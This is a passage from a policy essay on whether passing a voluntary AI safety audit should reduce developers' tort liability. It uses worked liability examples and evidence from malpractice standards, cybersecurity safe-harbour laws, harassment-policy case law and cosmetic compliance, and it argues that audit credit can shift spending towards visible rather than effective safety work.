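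The jump to 90% is an assumption, and an ordinary jury would be unlikely to jump that far on hearing that a developer had skipped a voluntary audit. Legislators could produce a similar jump by shifting the burden of proof. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report on harms from AI agents, suggests presuming the developer liable if the plaintiff shows that her injury resulted from a departure from industry best practice or published reliability methods. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had followed the standards or, where none existed, that it had reasonable safeguards. This is nearly the reverse of Ohio's presumption, and a failed audit could be the plaintiff's best evidence of a departure.

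### Developers who cannot pay

If the developer in the first example had only $20 million in assets, it couldn't lose more than that. With the same liability chances of 70% and 30%, carelessness would cost it $1.4 million a year and care would cost $4.24 million, so it would not do the safety work.

No rule about audit evidence changes this, because even if courts always held careless developers liable and never held careful ones liable, carelessness would cost 10% × $20 million, or $2 million, while care would cost $4 million. Under ordinary negligence, a developer in the example needs about $69 million in assets for care to be cheaper.

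A low chance of being sued has the same effect, because Shavell's formula multiplies the two. If the liability chances apply only when victims sue, a developer with ample assets would still choose to be careless when fewer than 69% of accidents led to a suit. Published audit findings might help a little by prompting more victims to sue.

Large developers can pay for a $100 million accident, but they face the same problem with a catastrophe that costs more than everything they own. Beyond that point, a worse catastrophe doesn't increase what they pay. In theory, direct requirements are therefore better for the worst risks. A voluntary audit with a legal reward is a poor substitute because the reward is protection from a judgment the developer could never have paid in full. Haykel adds that a developer short of cash may skip the audit, leaving some of the more dangerous products outside the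 scheme.

Haykel also suggests capping certified developers' damages instead of giving them immunity, to preserve some deterrence. In the worked example, a $50 million cap has the same effect as halving the plaintiff's chance of winning, so it helps only if the auditor meets the same 15% test. The cap's one advantage is that it doesn't affect smaller claims, so a person with an ordinary injury could still recover in full.

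### Products that liability keeps off the market

Besides choosing how careful to be, a developer can choose not to release its product, and the best theoretical case for a compliance defence starts from that choice. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that a firm's product benefits society more than it benefits the firm, that the government can't subsidise the firm, and that courts and regulators both make mistakes about which firms need to take precautions. A safe firm may then decide not to go ahead with a useful product because a court might wrongly hold it liable.

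In one model, a regulator classes firms as safe or unsafe before any harm occurs. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe firm for a safe one, firms classed as safe should be exempt from damages. If it sometimes does, they should still be exempt when the product benefits society so much that even unsafe firms do more good than harm without precautions. When the benefits are smaller, firms classed as safe should pay reduced damages, which keep out some unsafe firms without deterring safe ones.

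The argument works in the example if the audit is strict. Suppose the developer expects to earn $5 million a year from its product before paying for safety or liability. Under ordinary negligence, being careful would cost it $5.2 million and being careless $7.0 million, so it doesn't release the product. With an audit that passes 5% of careless developers and halves the plaintiff's chance of winning, being careful costs $4.66 million, so the developer releases a carefully made product. With an audit that passes 90% of careless developers, it releases a carelessly made one.

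Society gains from the careful release only if the product's total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost of $8 million a year, which is $4 million for the safety work and $4 million for the harm that remains. The benefit may exceed the cost for many AI products. But Shavell's survey warns that a firm that meets the negligence standard may release too many products, because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. The careful developer in the example pays for only $1.2 million of the remaining $4 million of harm, even before it gets a defence.

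Schwartzstein and Shleifer say their model leaves out firms that cannot pay damages, an omission that matters a great deal for the worst AI risks. Their regulator also exempts firms that it judges not to need precautions, whereas an AI auditor would certify developers for having taken them. The chance that the regulator mistakes an unsafe firm for a safe one corresponds to the careless pass rate in the example, and the case for exemption weakens as that chance rises.

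### Settlement

Most suits settle, but that alone doesn't change the example's conclusion. If both sides expect the same result at trial and settle halfway between the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the developer would pay, the developer pays about what it would have lost on average at trial.

The example changes if the harm is spread over many people. Suppose the $100 million consists of 2,000 losses of $50,000, and a trial would cost each victim $20,000. A victim can then credibly threaten to sue only if the chance of winning is above 40%. Victims of the careless developer have a 70% chance, so they can obtain a settlement, while victims of the careful developer have a 30% chance and can't. Being careful therefore costs the developer $4 million and being careless costs $7 million, so care saves $3 million.

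If the careless developer passes the audit, a plaintiff's chance of winning against it falls from 70% to 35%, and the claims are no longer worth bringing. If it passes 20% of the time, carelessness costs $5.6 million and the difference falls to $1.6 million. The careful developer gains nothing from its certificate, because nobody was going to sue it. In a case like this, any chance that careless developers will pass makes the audit harmful, unless lawyers can combine the claims and share the cost of a trial.

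Early settlement can cause a different distortion. Before discovery, the plaintiff's lawyers may not know whether the developer was careful, so they settle with careful and careless developers for similar amounts. If every claim settles as though the plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, carelessness costs $5 million and care costs $6 million. A strict audit is valuable here because nothing else distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. If careless developers pass 5% of the time, a pass that halved settlements would cut carelessness's advantage from $1 million to about $0.2 million, and a pass that ended the claim would make care cheaper by $0.55 million. This is probably the best case for giving an audit heavy weight, and it requires a strict auditor and plaintiffs who know very little.

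Legal fees also give a developer a reason to avoid accidents, however courts judge its care, because it pays its lawyers whether it wins or loses. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive, and argues that injurers should bear the litigation costs their accidents cause. If defending a suit cost $10 million, the advantage of care in the example would grow by $0.6 million. Admitting an audit as evidence preserves most of this added incentive, but immunity that ends the suit before discovery removes it.

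### Insurance

Liability insurance doesn't necessarily weaken the incentive for care. If the insurer can see what precautions the developer takes, it will charge $7.0 million if the developer is careless and $1.2 million if it is careful, so the developer faces the same choice as it would without insurance. If the insurer can't see them and charges everyone the same, the developer saves $4 million by skipping the safety work, and its premium doesn't rise. According to Shavell, insurers then cover only part of the loss, so that the insured firm keeps some reason to be careful. In the example, the developer would have to bear at least 69% of the loss itself to choose care.

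The insurer can observe audit results and charge a lower premium to developers that pass. For care to be worth its cost to a developer, the gap between the premiums for failing and passing must be at least $4.7 million if careless developers pass 5% of the time, and $5.7 million if they pass 20% of the time. The second figure is almost the entire $5.8 million difference in expected liability between careless and careful developers, so an insurer could hardly charge it. If careless developers pass as often as careful ones, no premium gap would make care worth its cost.

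An insurer could use the audit this way even if the court excluded it from evidence. Unlike a jury, an insurer loses money if it relies on a lenient auditor, so it has a reason to check the auditor's work. If the law required developers to insure against the harm they might cause, the developer with $20 million would have to pay a premium based on the full $100 million, which could give it a reason to be careful. That would work only if insurers were willing to cover such risks and could tell good safety work from bad.

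### Strict liability

If courts held the developer liable for every accident, being careless would cost it $10 million and being careful would cost it $8 million. The developer would pay up to $6 million for safety work that prevents $6 million of harm, and nobody would have to decide whether it had been careful. It would also pay for the accidents that still happened, so it would release the product only if the product's earnings covered them.

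An audit showing that the developer took care would be irrelevant in such a case, and it could weaken the incentive to take care if it swayed jurors anyway. If passing halved the plaintiff's chance of winning and careless developers passed 90% of the time, carelessness would cost the developer $5.5 million and care $6.2 million. This adds an economic argument for Pennsylvania's ban on compliance evidence in product cases.

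Strict liability would do little to make a developer careful if it couldn't pay for the harm it caused. A developer with $20 million in assets would expect to lose $2 million a year if it were careless and $0.8 million if it were careful, so the safety work would cost it $4 million and save it only $1.2 million.

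## Evidence from medicine and cybersecurity that recognised standards change conduct

The worked example assumes that developers know what a court will count as care and adjust their work to it. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from medicine. Many American states changed the standard that courts apply to doctors, at different times over several decades, so economists could compare what doctors did before and after.

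### From local to national standards of care

In most malpractice suits, the patient must prove that the doctor departed from the customary practice of other doctors. The traditional "locality rule" limited this comparison to doctors in the same area. As Frakes (2013) explains in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, the rule also required the patient to find a local doctor to testify about local practice, which was difficult because few doctors wanted to testify against a colleague. Many states first relaxed the restriction on witnesses, so that a New York doctor could testify about practice in South Carolina. Later, most states also dropped the local standard and judged doctors by national practice.

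When a state judged malpractice by local practice, an obstetrician in a state with unusually few caesareans could defend herself by showing that she had done what other doctors there did. Once the state adopted a national standard, a patient's lawyer could ask why she hadn't done what most American obstetricians would have done. Michael Frakes, an economist and law professor, compared states before and after they adopted the national standard with states that did not adopt it, for a range of obstetric and cardiac procedures. After a state adopted the standard, the gap between its rate of using a procedure and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. He found no sign that patients' health changed.

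Frakes et al. (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found a similar pattern in county surgery rates, and the pattern was stronger in rural counties. Part of the shift may come from changes in which doctors practise in a state, since *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* proposes that doctors move to places where the law favours the kind of medicine they know. Similarly, a demanding audit standard for AI might change which firms enter the market as well as what existing firms do.

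### What happened to the quality of care

Moving towards the national average is an improvement only for doctors who started below it. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, therefore separated states where care had been worse than average from states where it had been better. A national standard raised what courts expected of doctors in the first group and arguably lowered it in the second.

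The 2015 working paper by Frakes and Jena gives the estimates in detail. It uses hospital discharge records from 1977 to 2005, when about 16 states abandoned local standards. It measures the rates of four outcomes: deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, admissions that good care outside hospital should have prevented, serious tears in childbirth, and other preventable complications of delivery. A lower rate means better care on all four. The table converts the estimates from logarithms to percentages.

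| Change after a state adopted a national standard | Worse-than-average states, basic comparison | Worse-than-average states, allowing for other influences and existing trends | Better-than-average states, basic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | −7% | −10% (not significant) | +5% |
| Avoidable admissions | −42% | −29% | −1% |
| Serious tears in childbirth | −33% | −26% (not significant) | +5% |
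| Preventable delivery complications | −33% | −34% | +12% |

Care improved a great deal where the legal standard rose. It may have worsened slightly where the standard fell, but most of those changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The only possible exception was a rise in hospital deaths, and most of that rise came before the law changed.

A 42% fall in avoidable admissions is surprisingly large for a change in a legal rule, so I would treat the smaller estimates as safer.

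States with worse-than-average care improved only after the law changed, which makes it less likely that they were improving anyway. But only some of the 16 states were in that group on any one measure, so a few states may account for much of the result.

Frakes and Jena also studied caps on damages for pain and suffering, which nearly thirty states have adopted. They compare changing the standard of care to changing a speed limit, and capping damages to reducing the fine for speeding. The caps had almost no effect on quality of care, and the data rule out a worsening of more than about 7% on any of the four measures.

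Smaller malpractice penalties change doctors' conduct little, partly because insurance premiums usually don't depend on a doctor's own record of claims. Frakes and Jena stress another reason, which is that a standard based on custom requires most doctors to do only what they already do. The same would be true of an audit that checked a developer against common industry practice or its own safety framework. However much weight courts gave that audit, a developer that already met the standard would have no new reason to improve.

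The finding that doctors didn't cut back on care is more encouraging than Shavell's model, in which firms reduce their care to a low standard if meeting it ends every lawsuit. But doctors had less to gain from cutting back than an AI developer might have. American doctors have mostly earned fees for each service, so providing less care seldom saved them money, and the new standard didn't guarantee that a doctor who met it would win in court. The developer in the worked example saves $4 million a year by skipping its safety work. Rogers's device makers, whose products became safer when they lost a compliance defence, are probably a better guide to how a company would behave.

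### Guidelines as a defence for doctors

Safe harbours, which protect people from liability if they follow a specified standard, are a more direct precedent for an audit defence. In the early 1990s, a few states tried safe harbours based on clinical guidelines, which recommend how to treat a particular condition. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), written for a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reviews the results.

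Maine ran the best-documented trial. For five years, doctors in four specialties could join and use compliance with any of 22 guidelines as an affirmative defence. Depending on the specialty, 58% to 90% of doctors joined. But the guidelines covered only 3% to 4% of medical practice in the state, and after five years insurers had reported just one claim in which a doctor used the defence. Florida's trial covered only caesareans, and 20% of obstetricians joined. Its evaluators knew of no case in which a doctor had used the defence.

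Evaluators compared obstetric care in Maine with earlier care there and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Participating doctors changed significantly more than other doctors in one respect, becoming more likely to follow the guideline on fetal distress. Caesarean rates fell, but at least as much in the comparison groups. Only one doctor in five reported changing their practice because of the project, and many said they had already been following the guidelines. Nobody studied whether the project improved the health of mothers or babies.

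Oregon never adopted a safe harbour, but *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) estimated what one would have done, using malpractice claims that closed between 2002 and 2009. The researchers assessed whether a guideline applied to each case, whether the doctor had followed it, and whether a safe harbour would have changed the result. Mello and Kachalia report that a guideline applied in only about 15% of the full sample of 907 claims, even on the generous assumption that every guideline in a national database would count.

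A safe harbour would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in 1% of 266 claims, presumably those that had ended in a payment. Ubel (2014) gives the number as three. One reason was the shortage of guidelines, and another was that doctors who had followed one usually won anyway. Courts in every state already let expert witnesses discuss guidelines, so the formal defence would have added little. California's clause is likely to have a similarly small effect for the same reason.

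Ubel reports that 14 more claims might have succeeded if patients could also have used the guidelines against doctors. The possible gain in safety was larger. Doctors had followed the guideline in only half of the cases where one applied. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, reviewers thought that following it could have avoided the injury in 63.1% of the cases where doctors had departed from it. That is 41 injuries, or about 4.5% of all the claims. In one example, a doctor could have given a patient at high risk of blood clots a drug to prevent them.

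This is why Kachalia and colleagues expected patients to gain more than defendants. But their study measured how much harm better compliance could prevent, not whether a legal defence would improve compliance. Their sample also came from malpractice claims, which follow treatment that went badly, so doctors in general probably follow guidelines more often than the sampled doctors did. Doctors who already win when they follow a guideline gain little from a new defence. If a safe harbour did improve care, it would probably do so by drawing doctors' attention to the guideline or by letting patients use it against them.

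The medical version has an advantage over many audits because giving the drug is itself the precaution. A doctor who failed to give it can't easily claim to have complied, so in the terms of the worked example, careless doctors would rarely pass. An auditor who reviews a developer's written procedures can't tell from them whether the developer follows them.

### Cybersecurity programmes as a defence

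In 2018 Ohio became the first state to apply the idea to data security, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. Its law offers businesses a defence against tort claims alleging that their failure to use reasonable security controls led to a data breach. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the business must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that includes administrative, technical and physical safeguards.

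The programme must also "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Hospitals and banks can instead rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The programme's scale must suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of security tools and the resources available.

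Unlike Ohio's AI bill, the cybersecurity law doesn't require an audit. A business could offer an auditor's report as evidence, but it would still have to persuade the court that it had followed its own programme. If hackers got in because an employee ignored a rule about updating software, the victims could argue that the business hadn't complied. The AI bill would not require such proof from a developer whose system an IVO had verified.

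The drawback of that safeguard is that the defence doesn't greatly reduce what the parties have to argue about. Whether a programme was reasonable for the firm's size and the sensitivity of its data is close to the question a jury would decide in an ordinary negligence suit. A business with a strong statutory defence would often have had a good case without it.

Other states have followed with laws that vary in how much protection they give. Utah lets a business design its own "reasonable security program" within certain requirements, and asks only that the business "reasonably complies" with it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that this wording could give broader protection than Ohio's. Connecticut's 2021 law is much narrower. It stops courts from awarding punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, but still allows ordinary compensation (Gavejian and Lazzarotti,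 2021).

The number of US states with cybersecurity safe harbour laws depends on the definition. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) reports that RIMS, a society of risk managers, counts six: Connecticut, Iowa, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee and Utah. Hyperproof's *Cyber Safe Harbor Laws in the US* also lists six, but has Oklahoma and Texas in place of Oregon and Tennessee.

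Eight years after Ohio's act, there appears to be no published count of how often defendants have used any of these defences, and no study of whether they reduced breaches. Supporters of AI safe harbours can therefore cite these laws as evidence that legislators like the idea, but not that it improves safety.

Measuring the effect would be hard. Ohio's defence covers only claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, so it may give a company with customers nationwide little reason to change its security. Many data breach suits also settle, or fail because the victims can't show a concrete injury, before anyone examines the company's security programme. Researchers would have to rely on reported breaches, and companies don't detect or disclose every breach.

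The nearest good evidence comes from breach notification laws. Between 2003 and 2018, every state began to require firms to tell people when a breach had exposed their data. Supporters expected the embarrassment and cost to make firms improve their security. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that breaches fell. These laws made breaches more costly without setting a standard for preventing them, so they resemble the medical damage caps more than the national standard of care. The parallel is loose, however, because notification laws can also reveal breaches that firms would once have kept quiet, which could hide a real improvement.

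### How AI audits compare

The medical standards improved conduct when following them prevented injuries. A national standard improved care in states where doctors had been getting worse results than doctors elsewhere, and the standard for clot prevention works because the drug stops clots. For AI, nobody has shown that developers with better audit results injure fewer people. That link is much easier to establish for tests of behaviour than for audits of internal controls. If an assistant gives unsafe advice in 2% of its answers about combining drugs, halving that rate should roughly halve the number of users who receive such advice.

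The national standard also relied on better practice that already existed elsewhere. It helped doctors who were behind catch up, but there is little sign that it improved the best doctors' practice. An AI standard based on what the leading developers do could similarly improve smaller firms' safety work, but it would do little about dangers that the leaders don't know how to prevent.

Standards also have to be specific enough to follow. The guideline that Maine's doctors measurably followed more often was the one on fetal distress, which dealt with a particular situation in the delivery room. Most AI audits have no standard that specific. Standards can also leave most injuries uncovered. Medicine has thousands of guidelines, but they applied to only 15% of Oregon's claims. People ask general-purpose assistants about medicine, law, money and their personal lives, so AI standards would probably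 cover a smaller share of injuries for many years.

NIST's cybersecurity framework is broad enough to suit businesses of every size because it describes what security should achieve and leaves most of the details to them. Two firms can both conform to it with very different levels of protection. A court then has to decide what was reasonable for each, and the firms don't know the answer in advance. A broad AI standard on "risk management" would probably work the same way.

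Doctors perform the same tasks many times and leave records, so changes in their performance can be measured. In Frakes and Jena's data, a typical state had about 600 sampled deliveries a year, enough to show whether injuries to mothers were rising or falling. An AI assistant's performance is even easier to measure, because it may answer a million drug questions a month and the developer can log every answer. An auditor who put 10,000 such questions to a model with a 2% error rate would measure that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, so a fall to 1% would be obvious.

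Decisions about whether to release a new model differ because a developer makes only a few a year, each concerns a different system, and outsiders seldom see the discussion. If the fear is that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, there may be no past accidents to compare with the audit results. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its procedure, but not whether following it made a disaster less likely.

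Standards also have to stay current. Mello and Kachalia cite outdated guidelines as one explanation for the disappointing results in Maine, and medicine changes slowly compared with AI. Ohio gives businesses a year to adopt a revised cybersecurity framework, which would be too long for an AI standard because a developer may replace its model several times in that period. A rule about outcomes would stay current longer than a rule about methods. For example, a test for unsafe answers about warfarin would remain useful however the next model is built, as long as the auditor writes new questions and tests the version that people are using.

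These comparisons suggest starting with narrow standards for common, measurable harms, such as bad advice about medicines. The woman with the stomach haemorrhage could then show that the assistant did not meet a specific standard, and a developer that met the standard could show that it had addressed the risk that injured her. For the rarer, more serious dangers that embedded evaluators mostly study, nobody can yet write a rule as definite as "give this patient the drug".

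## When firms work for the audit and not for safety

When a doctor follows the guideline on blood clots, the patient gets a drug that protects them. An AI developer, however, can often do well in an audit without protecting anyone. The worked example of careful and careless developers assumed that each had a fixed chance of passing, but real developers can improve their chances by spending money on whatever the auditor examines, and some of that money will come out of other safety work.

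### How money moves towards what an auditor can see

Suppose the company behind the assistant that approved the ibuprofen has a safety budget it can't increase. Some of the money pays for work that leaves a record, such as written procedures, signed release forms and a standard set of test questions. The rest pays for work an outsider would hardly notice, such as an engineer reading strange conversations, following up a pharmacist's complaint, or spending a week finding out why the model fails to account for a user's mention of warfarin ten messages earlier.

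Without audit evidence, a company spends each safety dollar where it prevents the most harm that the company would have to pay for. If courts go easier on developers that pass an audit, a dollar spent on work that auditors can see also raises the chance of passing, while a dollar spent on work they can't see still only prevents harm. The company therefore shifts money to visible work until the last dollar is worth the same to it in either place. At that point, another dollar of unseen work would prevent more harm than another dollar of visible work.

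A firm can end up working for the audit without anyone cheating. The manager who runs the release checklist can show what the money bought, while an engineer who reads through strange conversations with the model usually can't. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee were concerned about this when they warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when a reward has this effect. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. (A teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave pupils the answers to a statewide test.) If the employer can measure one task and not the other, the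 best reward per unit of measured performance is

*a* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rs*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is the extent to which effort on one task makes the other harder for the worker, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The denominator shrinks the reward when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) or the measure is noisy (*s*²).

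The top line, which matters most for audits, is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it crowds out. If the crowded-out work is worth more, the best reward is negative, even when the measure is perfectly accurate. But if doing one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger. This may be true of an audit that requires good incident records, because engineers who keep them find faults more easily.

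Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure, but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. This assumes the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus. A developer has similar reasons to do unseen safety work, including its reputation, its engineers' pride and the damages it would pay after an accident, though an audit defence weakens the last of these.

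Their analysis of fast-food restaurants helps explain why that matters. Franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants usually get no sales bonus at all. In their model, franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong reward for sales doesn't tempt them to neglect it. Liability gives a developer a similar stake in preventing harm that nobody measures. California's clause adds a small reward for visible work and keeps that stake in place, whereas a defence that ends the lawsuit adds a large reward and removes the stake.

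### Splitting a safety budget

Invented figures make the size of the effect easier to see. A developer has $4 million a year to spend on safety. With no safety work, the chance of an accident that costs victims $100 million is 10% a year. The first $1 million spent on unseen work cuts that chance by 2.2 percentage points, and the second, third and fourth cut it by 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2 points. For visible work, the cuts are 1.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points. Courts hold the developer liable for half of its accidents, however it splits the money between the two kinds of work. Only visible work improves its chance of passing the audit.

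| Visible / unseen work | Chance of accident | Chance of passing | Expected liability, no audit | Pass cuts the plaintiff's chance by a tenth | Pass cuts it by half | Pass ends the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0m / $4m | 5.3% | 0% | $2.65m | $2.65m | $2.65m | $2.65m |
| $1m / $3m | 4.0% | 20% | $2.00m | $1.96m | $1.80m | $1.60m |
| $2m / $2m | 4.3% | 50% | $2.15m | $2.04m | $1.61m | $1.08m |
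| $3m / $1m | 5.5% | 90% | $2.75m | $2.50m | $1.51m | $0.28m |
| $4m / $0m | 7.5% | 100% | $3.75m | $3.38m | $1.88m | $0 |

With no audit, the developer chooses the safest split, which puts $3 million into unseen work and leaves a 4.0% chance of an accident. It chooses the same split when passing the audit cuts the plaintiff's chance of winning by only a tenth. When passing cuts that chance by half, the developer's cheapest option is to put $3 million into visible work, and the chance of an accident rises to 5.5%. When passing ends the lawsuit, the developer puts everything into visible work, and the chance of an accident rises to 7.5%.

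In the last case, the audit raises victims' expected harm by $3.5 million a year. The developer spends as much on safety as before and gets a clean audit report every year, so a court that looked at its budget and reports would see nothing wrong.

### A defence built on policies and complaint procedures

American courts have long given employers credit for visible precautions against workplace harassment. Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for Boca Raton, Florida, from 1985 to 1990. Two supervisors repeatedly touched the women on the staff and made crude remarks to them. The city adopted a harassment policy in 1986 but never sent it to the lifeguards.

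In June 1998 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Faragher and applied the same rule that day in *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer is liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile workplace. But if the supervisor did not also dismiss, demote or otherwise formally penalise the employee, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid the harm. Under the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, an employee's unreasonable failure to use a complaint procedure will normally be enough to prove the second point.

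The Court clearly required more than just having a policy. Boca Raton lost without getting a chance to argue the defence because it had not distributed its policy, kept track of its supervisors' conduct, or assured employees that they could complain to someone other than the harasser. In principle, this is a demanding test of what an employer did.

Employers hardly had to change anything to respond to the rulings. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) reports that by 1998, 95% of companies already had grievance procedures for harassment and 74% had training. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (2020), by the same researchers, explains that many companies had acted after 1991, when Anita Hill testified to the Senate that the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas had harassed her. Worry about lawsuits and publicity drove much of this. The rulings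 gave legal value to what employers were already doing, and employers with a procedure had little legal reason to ask whether it worked. California's AI law could have the same effect, since it tells the state agency to consider existing standards, including those that AI developers publish.

### How judges treated the policies

Judges had been giving employers credit for formal policies long before 1998. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It measured "deference", in which a judge infers from the mere existence of something like a grievance procedure or a formal evaluation system that the employer did not discriminate. Deference became more common over time.

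In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up using the same opinions, trained law students coded how each judge treated 45 types of policy, office and procedure. They counted deference only when the judge ignored whether the policy, office or procedure was adequate, merely asserted that it was, or relied on it while admitting that it wasn't. In federal trial courts, 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s contained deference, and more than 35% did by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

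In one case, an appeals court held a dismissed worker's failure to use the company's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In another, a harassment policy required the employee to report first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". The 2000 ruling came after *Faragher* and is hard to reconcile with the reasons Boca Raton lost that case.

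Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a reduction of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of even a partial win. For an employee with the sample's average 43% chance, one such structure corresponded to a chance of about 20%. When a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the chance was about 19%, so an unexamined policy was nearly as favorable to the employer as one found adequate.

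Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that these figures can't prove that deference caused the losses. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy to support the result. But the pattern was just as strong in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, when judges must not draw inferences against the employee. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Both findings make it less likely that judges were citing the policy only to justify a decision they had already made.

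Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe, such as its motives. The suit over the stomach haemorrhage is similar in both respects, because an individual is suing a large company over how careful it was, and outsiders can't see much of that care. The judges in the study inferred good conduct from grievance procedures even though no statute had told them to, so an audit might influence courts more than the modest wording of California's clause suggests.

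The study covers only judges, but AI cases that reach trial would usually go to juries. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people respond similarly. Krieger and colleagues describe experiments by Kaiser and others (2013) in which people read about imaginary companies. White and male participants saw companies with diversity programmes as fair to minorities and women, even when the facts showed that the companies had disadvantaged those groups.

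### Whether the programmes reduced harassment

The number of harassment reports is an unreliable measure of a programme, since a good one may lead more people to report. Dobbin and Kalev therefore measured the share of managers who are women, which should rise after a firm adopts a programme that works, because women often leave their jobs after being harassed. They followed 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002 and compared each one before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

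In the 2020 article, training managers to notice trouble and step in was followed by gains of 5% to 6% for white, Black and Asian American women. Training all employees on forbidden behaviour was followed by a loss of more than 5% for white women. Grievance procedures did worst in companies with the fewest women managers, where the number of Black women in management fell by 14% and the numbers of Latina and Asian American women fell by 10% each. Retaliation is a likely reason. In one survey of federal workers, about two-thirds of women who had complained said they had suffered for it.

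The 2020 article concludes that most of these programmes do more harm than good. The 2019 results are more mixed, because on average across all employers the fall after grievance procedures was statistically clear only for Asian American women. A company may also introduce training just after a scandal, when women are already leaving, and the method would then wrongly attribute those departures to the training.

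Even with those doubts, the contrast between the two kinds of training shows what a checklist can miss. An auditor who asked whether a company trained its staff about harassment would have approved both, and a judge inclined to defer would have credited both, though one was followed by gains for women and the other by losses.

### Cosmetic compliance and the case against it

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec thinks this problem is general. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec points out that American law reduces or removes companies' liability if they have "effective" internal compliance structures, in fields from environmental protection to health care. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures deter misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't and may serve largely as "window-dressing". Courts can see that a company has a compliance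 department but not whether it changes anyone's behaviour, so companies build departments that reduce liability without reducing misconduct.

The harassment studies support much of this. Krieger and colleagues review research that found employers creating equal-opportunity offices without authority to change anything. An AI developer could similarly have a safety team that writes thorough reports but cannot delay a release.

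But this does not mean that every structure is cosmetic. Manager training seems to have helped, and the research that Krieger and colleagues review also found that government agreements with targets and timetables for hiring and promotion raised the numbers of women and minorities in management. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of a later book by Edelman, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. The harassment evidence suggests that they are more likely to work when someone checks their results and the company is held accountable for them.

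Supporters of AI audits have a better reply to Krawiec, whose argument depends on courts knowing too little about internal programmes. An auditor's job is to supply that knowledge, and one who spends months inside a company can learn things about its safety team that a judge never could. This is a good reason to prefer an outside audit to a company's own account of its policies, but only to the extent that the auditor can tell effective safety work from ineffective, which is often difficult for AI.

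A compliance programme that prevents injuries already saves the company money, because there are fewer injuries to pay for. Credit in court therefore adds proportionally the most to the value of programmes that prevent nothing, which is also an argument for withholding it.

### What a good AI audit result can leave out

An AI auditor would most naturally examine a model's test scores, but these can be a poor guide to what happens when people use the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave three language models descriptions of medical problems, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Nearly 1,300 members of the British public then worked through the same problems. Those who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used whatever source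 they liked, partly because users left out important details or misunderstood the models' answers.

Today's models are far stronger than those three, and the gap may have narrowed, but the woman with the sore back might show how it arises. An auditor asks, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen?", and a good model answers no. A real user asks about a sore back. She may mention the warfarin only if the assistant asks, or she may have mentioned it in a conversation last month. A developer working for the audit would perfect the answer to the auditor's question. Teaching the assistant to ask about other medicines might save more people without raising the audit score.

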